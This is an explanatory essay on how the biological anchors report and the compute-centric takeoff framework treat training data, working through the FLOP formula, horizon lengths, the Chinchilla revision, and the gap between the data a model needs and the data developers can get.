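# Data assumptions in the biological anchors and compute-centric AI forecasts

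## Two forecasts that measure AI training in computation

The biological anchors report and the compute-centric takeoff framework are two influential forecasts of advanced AI by researchers at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In his 2023 report on the compute-centric framework, Tom Davidson estimates how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it.

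Both forecasts express the requirements for such AI as an amount of computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Training also requires data, which can be text or another kind of experience. Cotra estimated how much data training needs and used that estimate in calculating the total computation, but she did not model whether developers could obtain the data. Davidson's framework has no term for data.

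### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. Developers start with random parameters and then train the network. They feed it an example, compare its output with the right answer, and adjust the parameters slightly so that the output would have been closer. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives the example of speech recognition, in which the network guesses the words in a recording and then receives the correct ones, millions of times over. Language models train on text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and learn to predict the next token. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra estimated would take a person about 3,000 years to read.

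Forecasters count computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In a simple network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A toy language model with 1,000 parameters therefore uses about 2,000 FLOP per token, or 20 million for a training text of 10,000 tokens. Doubling either the parameters or the text raises the total to 40 million, and doubling both raises it to 80 million. Adjusting the parameters takes extra computation, which also grows in proportion to the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

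In practice, larger networks are trained on more data, because they have more parameters to set and need more examples to set them well. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs. These formulas relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation. Cotra's central estimate was that the data a model needs grows in proportion to its number of parameters raised to the power of about 0.8. On that rule, a toy model with ten times the parameters needs about 63,000 tokens, and each token takes ten times as much computation to process. Training it therefore takes about 63 times the computation, or about 1.26 billion FLOP.

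A computation total does not determine the amount of data used, which also depends on the model's size. Twenty million FLOP is enough to run 10,000 tokens through the 1,000-parameter model, or 100,000 tokens through a model a tenth of the size.

Real training runs use so much computation that forecasters work in powers of ten and call each factor of ten an order of magnitude. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post looking back at both forecasts.

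### The 2020 report

To forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, Cotra asked in what year an AI project could afford the computation to train a single model whose copies, running in large numbers, would have that impact. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gave two reasons in a 2022 summary why this narrower question helps forecast TAI. Developers already build their best systems by training one big model. Training one big model is also a brute-force method, so the date Cotra's question gives is a soft upper bound on the date for TAI by any route.

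Cotra estimated the training requirement, which is the FLOP it would take to train TAI with the algorithms of 2020. To forecast how affordable that training would become, Cotra extrapolated three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest national economy.

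The training requirement was much harder to estimate because nobody had trained such a model. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into making a brain. This can be estimated from biology in several ways, and she worked out six estimates, the "anchors" of the title.

Three of the six anchors, the neural network anchors, start from a model that runs on about ten times the computation of a human brain and has around 300 trillion parameters. They differ in the effective horizon length, which is how much experience the model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a change to it helped. Cotra measured experience in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the amount a human would process in one second, which for text is about three tokens. Next-word prediction gives feedback almost immediately, while learning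 a new profession might give it only after months.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one human brain computes from birth to age 32, with a large upward adjustment | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-scale model, feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Model with brain-scale computation but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3×10³³ | 10% |
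| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-scale model, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-scale model, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The lifetime anchor shows how much judgement goes into these figures. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP each second and 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised the median a thousandfold, partly because existing models had already trained on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. She then lowered the probability of totals that companies could already afford, arguing that somebody would have trained TAI by then if those totals were enough. This raised the median to 10²⁸.

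Cotra estimated the total training FLOP directly for the lifetime and evolution anchors. For the other four, she first estimated the model's size, then used a scaling law to find how much data a model of that size needs, and multiplied to get the total FLOP.

The weights are Cotra's probabilities for each anchor. They add up to 90%, and the remaining 10% is for the chance that even the evolution figure is too low. The highest median is thirteen orders of magnitude above the lowest. Among the neural network anchors, horizon length accounts for seven of those orders of magnitude, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

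Combining the weighted anchors with the affordability trends gave a median year of 2052. Cotra rounded this to 2050, which Epoch AI explains as a way to avoid signalling too much precision. She also put the chance of TAI by 2036 at roughly 15%, as she recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022). She had shared these estimates as a draft for feedback, and wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that they were "very much in flux".

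### The 2023 framework

Davidson used much of this framework to estimate how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year. He estimated that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. He defined AGI as AI that could readily perform about 100% of the tasks as well as a human professional.

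He estimated the interval from the size of the effective FLOP gap and the speed at which it would be crossed. The gap is how many times more effective compute (physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) AGI needs than AI that can readily perform 20% of the tasks. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, from 10³² FLOP to 10³⁶ with 2020 algorithms, though he found anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence was thin and conflicting. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which took about 300 times the computation, suggested a gap of around five orders of magnitude, while the relation between brain size and intelligence in humans suggested two.

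The speed depends on how fast spending grows and how fast chips and algorithms improve. With best-guess inputs and only human investment driving progress, crossing the gap took about 12 years in Davidson's simulation. When he let partly capable AI speed up chip design, software research and the wider economy, the time fell to about 5 years. He then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from a range of values, and the median time was about 3 years. The crossing took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

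The same simulations gave a median date of 2043 for AGI. The Open Philanthropy report compares this with 2053 for the biological anchors forecast, slightly later than Cotra's round figure. Davidson's date is earlier because he included larger spending on training, AI's help with research, and the chance that running a weaker model for longer could replace some of the training. He used Cotra's distribution for the training requirement, with small adjustments, so the data assumptions behind her total carry over into his dates.

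### Why computation

Computation is useful for forecasting because people can count it and buy it. A forecaster can convert a requirement in FLOP into a sum of money, then use trends in prices and budgets to estimate the year when developers could afford it. A FLOP is also the same operation whether the model plays chess or writes essays. Epoch AI points out that "data" and "algorithms" have no standard units. A token of spam counts the same as a token from a chemistry textbook, and there is no obvious way to convert either into minutes of a robot's experience.

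Subjective time partly serves as a common measure for data. Cotra used it to compare GPT-3's 3,000 years of reading with 7,000 years of play for OpenAI's Dota system and 400,000 years for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system. These figures measure only duration, and a model may learn much less that is useful for other tasks from a year of StarCraft than from a year of reading.

Epoch AI argues that computation is plausibly the scarcest input, which would justify building a forecast on it better than ease of measurement alone. Several methods that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computation to run them at scale. By 2022 the computation used to train leading systems had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while one measure of algorithmic efficiency had risen 44-fold since 2012. According to scaling laws, more computation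 also improves performance predictably.

Events since then have mostly supported measuring AI training in computation, though not the forecast dates. Astral Codex Ten finds that AI improved through the construction of giant data centres, and that better algorithms acted as a multiplier on computation. But the pace in the forecasts was too slow. They had effective compute growing about 3.6-fold a year, while later estimates put the figure at 10.7, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than either author assumed. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI.

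This is good evidence that computation mattered, but weaker evidence that data did not matter, because developers did larger training runs only where they had found enough data for them.

### Needing data and being able to get it

If the toy model that needs 63,000 tokens were meant to learn a dead language of which only 20,000 tokens survive, nobody could carry out the training run as planned, even though any laptop could supply the computation. The data requirement, the amount a model must train on to reach a given ability, is 63,000 tokens. The data supply, the amount that exists or that people could collect or generate by a given date at a given cost, is 20,000 tokens. The run's computation total is 1.26 billion FLOP regardless of how much of the language survives.

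In a larger case, Cotra estimated the cost of training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed about 3 billion parameters, which makes the model larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, and one subjective hour of play for each piece of feedback. The result was 2×10²⁵ FLOP, or about $200 million. That amount covers the model's computation during the roughly 65 billion hours of play her scaling law implies, but not the games themselves. Practice on a single game would not teach a model to learn new ones, so a developer would have to license many different games, build them or write software to generate them. Cotra used the estimate to help explain why no such model existed yet, and she gave that explanation "assuming that training data is not a bottleneck".

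Karnofsky listed the same gap as one way the 2020 forecast might be too optimistic. He wrote that developers must find a way to give a model a huge number of tries at the task that matters, and that this could turn out to be prohibitively difficult. He still thought the forecast was more likely to put TAI too late than too early.

Cotra's forecast thus counts the full data requirement but leaves out the supply of data. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* starts from supply instead. For each bottleneck to larger training runs, it estimates how much of the input will be available and how large a run that amount would allow. It concludes that runs of 2×10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by the end of the decade.

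## How the 2020 report converts training data into computation

For four of the six anchors, Cotra calculated the training requirement with a single formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. The number of data points is K × P^α, where K and α are constants. Each data point is one effective horizon of experience.

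The data requirement is the total experience the model must process, which is H multiplied by the number of data points. Multiplying that by F gives the training computation. Suppose a toy model performs 2,000 FLOP per subjective second and needs 5,000 data points of 10 seconds each. It must process 50,000 subjective seconds, which takes 100 million FLOP. If it instead needed 50,000 data points of one second each, the computation would be the same, but its developers would have to find ten times as many examples.

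### From the brain to a number of parameters

Cotra's central value for F is 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the human brain, to allow for the crude network designs of 2020.

Cotra then derived P from F. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She reasoned that a model working at human speed would have to process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. Synapses in the brain fire about 0.1 to 2 times a second, people read about four words a second, and fighter pilots react in about a tenth of a second. These ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with F at 10¹⁶ could have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She settled on a ratio of about 30, which gives 3×10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She leaned towards the lower end of the parameter range because a model with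 fewer parameters needs less data, and she expected developers to take advantage of that.

An error in the estimate of the brain's computation affects the total twice, once through F and again through the amount of data, which depends on P and therefore on F. If F is ten times higher, P is also ten times higher, and the model needs about 6.3 times as many data points. The total rises 63-fold, which Cotra rounded to two orders of magnitude.

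### From parameters to data points

Cotra derived K and α in the second part of her report. According to Epoch AI, she drew on machine learning theory and experiments. In her 2022 update, she wrote that the exponent of 0.8 relied significantly on the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. The theory is less secure because, as *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later review of this part of the forecast, points out, researchers dispute whether classical learning theory applies to deep learning at all.

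Cotra gave both constants a range of possible values. The third part of her report uses a specific value for K, about 1,700, only in the video game example. With that value and α at 0.8, the rule gives these amounts of data:

| Model | Parameters | Data points | Data points per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 7.5×10⁸ | 2×10¹⁰ | 29 |
| Video game learner | 3×10⁹ | 6.5×10¹⁰ | 22 |
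| Brain-scale network | 3×10¹⁴ | 6.5×10¹⁴ | 2 |

Larger models need more data in total but less per parameter, because the exponent is below 1. The brain-scale figure is also the least certain. Researchers had fitted the rule to much smaller networks, and the further a model's size is from theirs, the more a small error in the exponent distorts the data estimate. Cotra noted that uncertainty about the exponent matters less for the genome anchor, which has about as many parameters as models that already existed.

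### The video game example

For example, Cotra applied the formula to the model that learns new video games. The model has 3×10⁹ parameters and a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. She set F at 10¹¹, about a tenth of her figure for a mouse brain, because mice can learn complex behaviour and the evidence for smaller animals is more ambiguous.

Raising 3×10⁹ to the power of 0.8 gives about 3.8×10⁷, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5×10¹⁰ data points. At an hour each, that is 2.3×10¹⁴ subjective seconds, or about 7.4 million years of play, 18 times as much as AlphaStar needed to master just StarCraft. Multiplying the seconds by F gives 2.3×10²⁵ FLOP, which Cotra rounded to 2×10²⁵. At her price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the run would cost about $200 million.

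The calculation printed in Cotra's report contains a slip. It has 10¹¹ where the number of parameters should be:

3,600 × 10¹¹ × (1,700 × (10¹¹)^0.8)

The printed expression comes to about 4×10²⁶ FLOP, or $4 billion, but Cotra gave the answer as 2×10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million. The expression mistakenly uses 10¹¹, the value of F, for P as well. Her answer follows from the 3 billion parameters she named just before the calculation, and she repeated the $200 million figure later in the report, so the error is in the printed expression and does not affect the result.

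### The Chinchilla revision

In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making language models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. They trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text, and Chinchilla performed better. Cotra wrote in her 2022 update that this result implied data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, which would make α in her formula 1 instead of 0.8.

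K has to change along with α. If α were 1 and K stayed at 1,700, a model would need 1,700 data points per parameter, or about 5,000 tokens at a horizon of one subjective second. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Cotra's original rule gives a brain-scale model between six and seven tokens per parameter at the same horizon. Using Chinchilla's ratio instead would roughly triple both the data and the computation.

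Cotra concluded that a transformative model needs more data than she had thought. Some readers of her update questioned whether the Chinchilla result should make a forecast later. One argued that Chinchilla had revealed a way to train with less compute, and that developers could still use the old method. Another replied that the effect depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. Cotra fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain and then calculated how much data it would need, so a higher data requirement raises her compute estimate. The same result would lower the estimate of a forecaster who started from a level of performance.

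Another commenter on the update doubted that the brain was a good guide to the model's size. An animal can double its data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, and both are very hard. Evolution may therefore have produced brains that are large for the amount of data they learn from, and a much smaller network could match a brain by training on more data. Someone else replied that larger models learn faster from the same new data, and that developers can increase computation much more easily than they can increase high-quality data.

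This disagreement depends partly on the price of data, which neither version of the scaling law includes. The Chinchilla rule gives the combination of model size and data that uses the least computation. A developer who also had to pay for each data point would do better with a larger model and less data.

### How long is a horizon?

The horizon ranges of the three neural network anchors span three orders of magnitude each, and within each range Cotra treated every factor of ten as equally likely. The median horizon is 32 seconds in the short range, 8.8 hours in the medium range and about a year in the long range. (Her report gives 8.8 hours as the lower limit of the long range, but a median of one year fits a lower limit of 12 days.)

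Multiplying the central values of F, H and P with K at 1,700 gives totals of about 2×10³², 2×10³⁵ and 2×10³⁸ FLOP, which are higher than the anchors' medians of 10³¹, 3×10³⁴ and 10³⁸. The two sets need not agree, because Cotra combined whole probability distributions, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians. The twentyfold gap in the short-horizon case still shows how rough any single set of inputs is.

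Cotra used customer service calls as an example of work with a short horizon. Developers could train a language model on text from the internet, then on transcripts of calls, and then on ratings of its answers. The horizon could hardly be longer than a call, which usually takes a few minutes. She expected it to be much shorter, because much of the training would teach the model to produce sensible English, with feedback on that almost word by word.

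Cotra argued for long horizons on the grounds that a single model would probably have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person to transform the economy. The standard training method needs far more examples than a person does, and she doubted that researchers could design by hand a method as efficient as human learning. She expected them to use meta-learning, in which a model practises learning many different things until it becomes a good learner. Each data point would then be a whole attempt to master a skill, which could take months. Evolution is a rough precedent, since natural selection seems to have shaped how animals learn, and its generations lasted several months or years on average.

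Cotra also saw ways to shorten the horizon. Developers can reward a model for steps that usually lead to success later, as parents praise a child for doing homework. They can also train it on short steps of reasoning and have it chain them together. The long-term part of a task may also be simple to learn. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system played it well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent fast-paced fighting made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra thought methods like these might shorten a horizon of several months by two or three orders of magnitude, which is partly why she considered the medium range most likely.

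Real tasks mix skills that take different amounts of time, so H has to be an average. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the data goes to one-second skills, the same share of what remains goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. If the share is 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the average is 4.4 years. Even in the 80% case, billion-second data points account for more than half of the total experience, though only about one data point in two million is that long. A small error in estimating how much long-horizon practice a model needs therefore causes a large error in its estimated training requirement.

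By 2022, Cotra had come to favour shorter horizons. She had decided that AI could transform the world by automating most AI research, and that models could do this without learning new skills as efficiently as people do. She also gave significant weight to a training requirement close to that of a brain-sized language model, with a horizon of about one subjective second. She had not seen much evidence that meta-learning took less computation than she had estimated, but she now thought that developers might not need it for the first transformative models.

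Researchers have since tested the role of horizon length in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a post summarising one such 2023 paper, partly supports Cotra's formula. Training computation still grew as a power of model size, with a similar exponent, and the multiplier varied a lot between environments.

But the number of samples was the sum of a fixed amount, which depended on the task, and an amount that grew with the horizon. If a task needs a million samples plus another thousand for each step of the horizon, lengthening the horizon from 100 steps to 1,000 raises the number of samples from 1.1 million to 2 million, whereas a proportional rule would give a tenfold increase. The same post warns that this finding leaves out the effect of rare rewards, which could raise the requirement again.

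*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes that training computation is quite hard to predict from horizon length, though the idea may still be useful qualitatively. This is a serious problem for the 2020 forecast because horizon length accounts for most of the difference between its neural network anchors.

### What each anchor implies about data

Cotra gave 75% of her probability to the four anchors that the formula covers. She gave another 15% to the lifetime and evolution anchors, which do not specify the size of the model or the amount of data.

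| Anchor | Data |
|---|---|
| Short-horizon neural network | Calculated for a brain-scale model, with data points of up to 17 minutes |
| Medium-horizon neural network | The same number of data points, each lasting 17 minutes to 12 days |
| Long-horizon neural network | The same number of data points, each lasting 12 days to 32 years |
| Genome | Calculated for 750 million parameters, with data points of 1 to 32 years |
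| Lifetime | Not specified |
| Evolution | Not specified |

The three neural network anchors have the same number of data points because they have the same distribution of model sizes. They differ in how much experience goes into each data point. The short-horizon model could learn mostly from text. For the long-horizon model, Cotra imagined many copies competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds, in episodes that last several subjective years. She also considered giving the model a few subjective years to write a novel or prove a theorem and then having a person judge the result.

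With the genome anchor, the data points are at least as long as in the long-horizon case, but the formula gives about 30,000 times fewer of them. Cotra described two ways this could work. In the first, researchers would design a model with only 750 million parameters that performs as much computation as a brain, much as a compact genome gives rise to a large brain. She was quite sceptical of this, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations at every step, and nobody knew how to build such a network. In the second, which she found more plausible, developers would train an ordinary large network mostly on short data points, and the size of the genome would indicate how many long ones they had to add.

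Cotra tested the genome anchor on the video game example. Mice and humans have genomes of about the same size, so she used 750 million parameters again, this time with one hour-long data point per parameter. The training run would cost only two to three million dollars. Nobody had built such a model, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor. This argument works only if developers could have obtained 750 million hours of suitable play. If they could not, a lack of data might explain why the model did not exist, even though the computation was cheap.

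The lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP would let a brain-scale model process 10¹² subjective seconds of experience. This is far more than a human lifetime, so despite its name, the anchor does not imply that a model could learn from one lifetime of experience. Cotra's scaling rule calls for about 650 times as much data, even with a horizon of one second. The anchor can therefore be right only if a much smaller model is enough, or if researchers can train a large model on far less data than the rule requires. Cotra thought both were unlikely.

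The evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP allows even more choice of model size and data. Cotra suggested that developers could use it to train a model a hundred times larger than her central estimate, with the amount of data that existing trends would predict. They could also train a smaller model on much more data, or let the model grow during training as brains did over evolutionary time. The total is enough for 10²³ subjective seconds at 10¹⁸ FLOP per subjective second, or 10²⁵ at 10¹⁶.

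### What the total pays for

The formula covers processing the data but not acquiring it, whether developers collect text, pay people to judge the model's work or build a simulated world. It also leaves out the computation needed to run a simulated world.

Cotra deliberately left out the computation needed to supply the training data. A reader quoted her reasons in a discussion of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Text, images and video need almost no computation beyond what the model itself uses. Simulated worlds are less clear-cut, because game-playing systems used roughly as much computation as the games they played. Cotra still thought the model would probably account for most of the computation, since larger models could keep improving in the same games. If the model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective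 second (F), a simulation would have to use another 10¹⁶ to double the total.

The post argues that this assumption is hardest to defend for the evolution anchor, because the environment in which animals evolved may be at least as complex as their brains. One commenter on the post tried to estimate how much computation simulating that environment would take. Cotra had estimated the computation of all animal brains at about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Adding less than half that amount for the environment could provide about as much computing power as a high-end graphics card for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface. Using one card for every worm-sized animal would instead raise the anchor's total by about seven orders of magnitude.

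The commenter thought that worms did not need that much detail. Others replied that animals and objects move between squares, and that simulations might not become cheaper as quickly as training does. Nobody in the discussion could say how detailed a world must be for intelligence to evolve in it. The answer would make little difference to Cotra's median date, because she gives the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%. It matters more to people who treat that anchor as an upper limit on the computation TAI could require.

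Developers would also have to create the simulated world before running it. A FLOP total does not include that programming work, or the time a person spends reading and judging a model's novel. For the long-horizon anchor, Cotra noted that the model would have to run much faster than real time, because training would otherwise take too long. It could therefore get only a tiny proportion of its data from interacting with people.

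## What the 2020 report said about obtaining data and environments

Cotra wrote several times that her conclusions hold only if developers have the data and environments they need. She stated these conditions in the text around the model, but they don't change any of its numbers. Epoch AI describes the framework as treating computation as "a key bottleneck" to progress, which leaves room for other bottlenecks.

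### The conditions Cotra stated

The broadest condition on data is in the fourth part of the report, where Cotra replies to objections. She thought researchers could probably train TAI within a few years of trying, using the algorithms of 2020, an amount of computation between a human lifetime's and evolution's, and (in brackets in the original) "arbitrary amounts of training data". She added that her model would not be useful to anyone who thought this claim improbable. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) quotes the passage.

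The claim is about hypothetical researchers who have limited time and computation but as much data as they want. The training requirement is therefore the computation needed to train TAI if data were unlimited.

Cotra acknowledged this limitation. To be "maximally precise", she wrote, she would have to lower the probability of TAI to account for the chance that "datasets and environments are not available by the time the computation is available". She did not say by how much. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance of TAI by 2050, and a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the data would be ready by then if the computation were. That reader should lower the 50% to 40%. Without this adjustment, Cotra's date is a soft upper bound on when TAI will arrive only if the data is also ready in time.

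Cotra's assumption that training data was not a bottleneck also affects how to interpret evidence. In the video game example, it left two explanations for the lack of such a model: existing models were too small, or their horizons were too short. More computation can fix both. If developers had instead lacked enough different games to train on, the model's absence would be little evidence of how much computation the task needs.

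Cotra's wider argument depends on the same assumption. One reason to doubt that scaling up 2020 methods would produce TAI was that models had not clearly shown they could learn new skills quickly. She replied that they might be too small. By her estimates, the models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and their actual abilities seemed consistent with this. This helped her reach a probability of about 80% that the long-horizon anchor, or one requiring less compute, would be enough.

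Cotra did not repeat the condition when she lowered the probability of training compute totals that companies could already afford. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, roughly what AlphaStar used, and partly discounted totals up to 10²⁷. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train, and she reasoned that companies would have spent far more if they expected a large profit. The change removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

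But a company that can afford the computation can still fail to build TAI because it lacks the data. In that case 10²⁵ FLOP might still be enough, and developers would be waiting for data instead of cheaper chips. Cotra's adjustment attributes the whole delay to computation, so it may raise the estimated training requirement more than the evidence justifies.

### What the 10% covers

The 10% of Cotra's probability that lies outside the six anchors is her estimate of the chance that TAI needs more computation than even the evolution anchor predicts, "even given access to the requisite data and environments". It is not a general allowance for things that could go wrong, such as a shortage of data.

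Suppose 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough to train TAI, but only with recordings of millions of people at work, which nobody can get permission to make. This case belongs to the 90%, because the computation would have been enough if the data had existed. According to a footnote, an anchor counts as correct if any successful training run uses an amount of computation in its range, whatever method the researchers use.

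Cotra noted that a model might need orders of magnitude more experience than ten data points per parameter, which could push the training requirement above the long-horizon anchor. Her forecasting model can represent this larger requirement because extra data takes extra computation to process. It does not capture a data shortage, because data that nobody can obtain adds nothing to the computation total.

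Cotra's reasons for choosing 10% also concern computation. AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft with less computation than animal brains performed in a single second of evolution. Engineers could improve on natural selection by using smaller populations and building environments that test more cleanly for the desired behaviour. The evolution anchor's total would be enough to train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020, on much more data than existing trends predict. The second and third reasons presuppose that someone could build the environments and find the data. She thought 25% would also be defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%.

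On the next page, she described the 90% as the chance that the evolution anchor or something requiring less compute would work "given 2020 architectures and algorithms", this time without mentioning data. At least one participant in the forum dispute concluded that about half of the remaining 10% covered data and environments.

Cotra assumed that nobody will develop TAI this century if the requirement exceeds the evolution anchor, so her model caps the probability of TAI by 2100 at 90%. A reader who sees a 20% chance that a lack of data will block TAI all century should lower that cap to 72%, unless they believe the remaining 10% already includes this risk.

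Readers could also represent a century-long shortage by raising the 10%, but that would not work for a shorter delay. If the data arrived ten years after the computation became affordable, the forecast date should be up to ten years later, and Cotra's model has no input for this.

### Remarks about cost and feasibility

Cotra also mentioned supply in passing. She thought models trained with short horizons could automate over 5% of the economically valuable work people do, or make it much more efficient. Her examples included telemarketing, scheduling meetings, finding citations, and folding or gluing things in factories. All this work comes in short, repetitive pieces, and developers can clearly define what data or environment a model should train on.

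She added that it might not yet be "economically or logistically feasible" to train some of these models. She claimed only that researchers could probably design a training problem that a large enough model would solve with a typical amount of data. Her list therefore describes what models could learn if someone supplied the training material.

Training data and environments are much easier to obtain for some jobs than for others. Programming is one of the easier cases. By 2020, the code-completion tool TabNine had been trained on about two million files from the code-sharing site GitHub, and a Microsoft model had been trained on 1.2 billion lines of code. Cotra pointed out that developers could also get feedback by checking whether a program runs and passes its tests, and that the model could write some of the tests. Factory work has no comparable archive. She suggested saving money on equipment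 by training partly in simulation, as OpenAI had done with a robot that manipulates a Rubik's cube. A personal assistant would need to understand what its user wants, and much of the evidence for that is in private messages.

Cotra also mentioned the price of data when she discussed skills that take a long time to learn. If developers could not teach an AI some of these skills with "an affordable amount of data and computation", people might do those parts of the work, and the AI could still have a transformative effect.

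Cotra expected the supply of data and environments to improve. Methods for replacing long-horizon training with shorter tasks would need a lot of infrastructure and know-how, so she thought them more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more probable over time, whereas hers keeps the same probabilities in every year.

### Self-play in simulated worlds

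For the long-horizon anchor, Cotra imagined simulated worlds in which a model would gain experience through self-play, training with copies of itself. She hoped to reproduce a process that may have made humans intelligent, in which slightly cleverer people could win more allies and outwit more enemies, putting pressure on everyone else to become cleverer too.

Self-play keeps providing useful data as a model improves, because the model's opponent is a copy of itself and improves at the same rate. A fixed collection of chess problems stops being useful once the model can solve them all. Self-play also does not require developers to record human players.

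Cotra's example was an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simple simulated world. Over many games, they developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them. She called this a very small-scale version of her idea. It is also easier, because hide-and-seek has clear rules for who wins. In a richer world, developers would have to decide what to reward and would need some reason to expect the resulting skills to be useful outside it. Cotra's answer to the second problem was meta-learning, which would let the model learn a skill such as accounting from about as much instruction as a person needs.

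The need to run faster than real time limits which sources developers can use. Cotra suggested that a model might spend a few subjective years on a novel in a few hours of real time, almost 9,000 times normal speed. A simulation can run that fast with enough computing power, but laboratory experiments and customers considering an offer can't be sped up that much.

The number of examples needed is another reason people could supply only a little of the data. The report's scaling rule gives about 650 trillion data points for a brain-scale model. If each data point were a novel that a person had to judge, everyone alive would have to read about 80,000 novels.

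### Making human judgments go further

Cotra suggested that developers could train a model with a small amount of human feedback by first using human ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would approve of an action. The reward model could then rate the main model's behaviour as many times as training requires. For imitation, developers could instead use a limited number of recordings to train a model to detect how far an action departs from what a person would have done.

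Using a reward model saves the most human effort if judging is much simpler to learn than acting, so that the reward model can be much smaller than the main one. If it had a thousandth of the parameters and followed Cotra's scaling rule, it would need about 250 times fewer examples, because 1,000 to the power of 0.8 is about 250. For a brain-scale main model, that is still 2.6 trillion human ratings, or more than 300 from every person alive. Developers would have to reduce that number further, perhaps by starting with a model that had already learned a great deal from text. The reward model's own ratings also contain no new information from people, so any mistake it has learned will recur throughout training.

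The structure of a task could also reduce the amount of data developers need. Cotra expected that a large enough model trained on sums of increasing length would eventually learn the rules of arithmetic. It would then be able to do sums far longer than any it had seen, so developers would not need to supply examples of every length.

Cotra also imagined an agent with a body that is hard to control, which earns a reward only if it keeps moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move the body is complicated, but the agent gets feedback on it quickly. Once it can move, it has very little left to learn about going left, so it needs few of the 10,000-step attempts. If it needs a million one-step examples and 100 long ones, the average horizon is about two steps. Cotra did not know how well this example represented real training.

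Some of Cotra's suggestions resemble current practice. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* describes developers augmenting high-quality internet data, paying experts to demonstrate tasks, and building environments for reinforcement learning. Cotra's customer service example also combined internet text with human demonstrations.

### The cost of running the environment

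Cotra expected that an environment would take much less computation to run than the model, and one of her arguments for shorter horizons depends on this. In some tasks, the model acts only at the beginning, so developers can save computation by switching it off while the consequences unfold in the environment.

Suppose a model acts for one day and its decision takes another 99 days to play out. Suppose also that the model uses 100 units of computation a day and the environment uses one. Running both for all 100 days takes 10,100 units. Running the model only on the first day, with the environment still running for all 100, takes 200 units, about a fiftieth as much. If the environment uses as much computation as the model, the same change reduces the total only from 20,000 units to 10,100.

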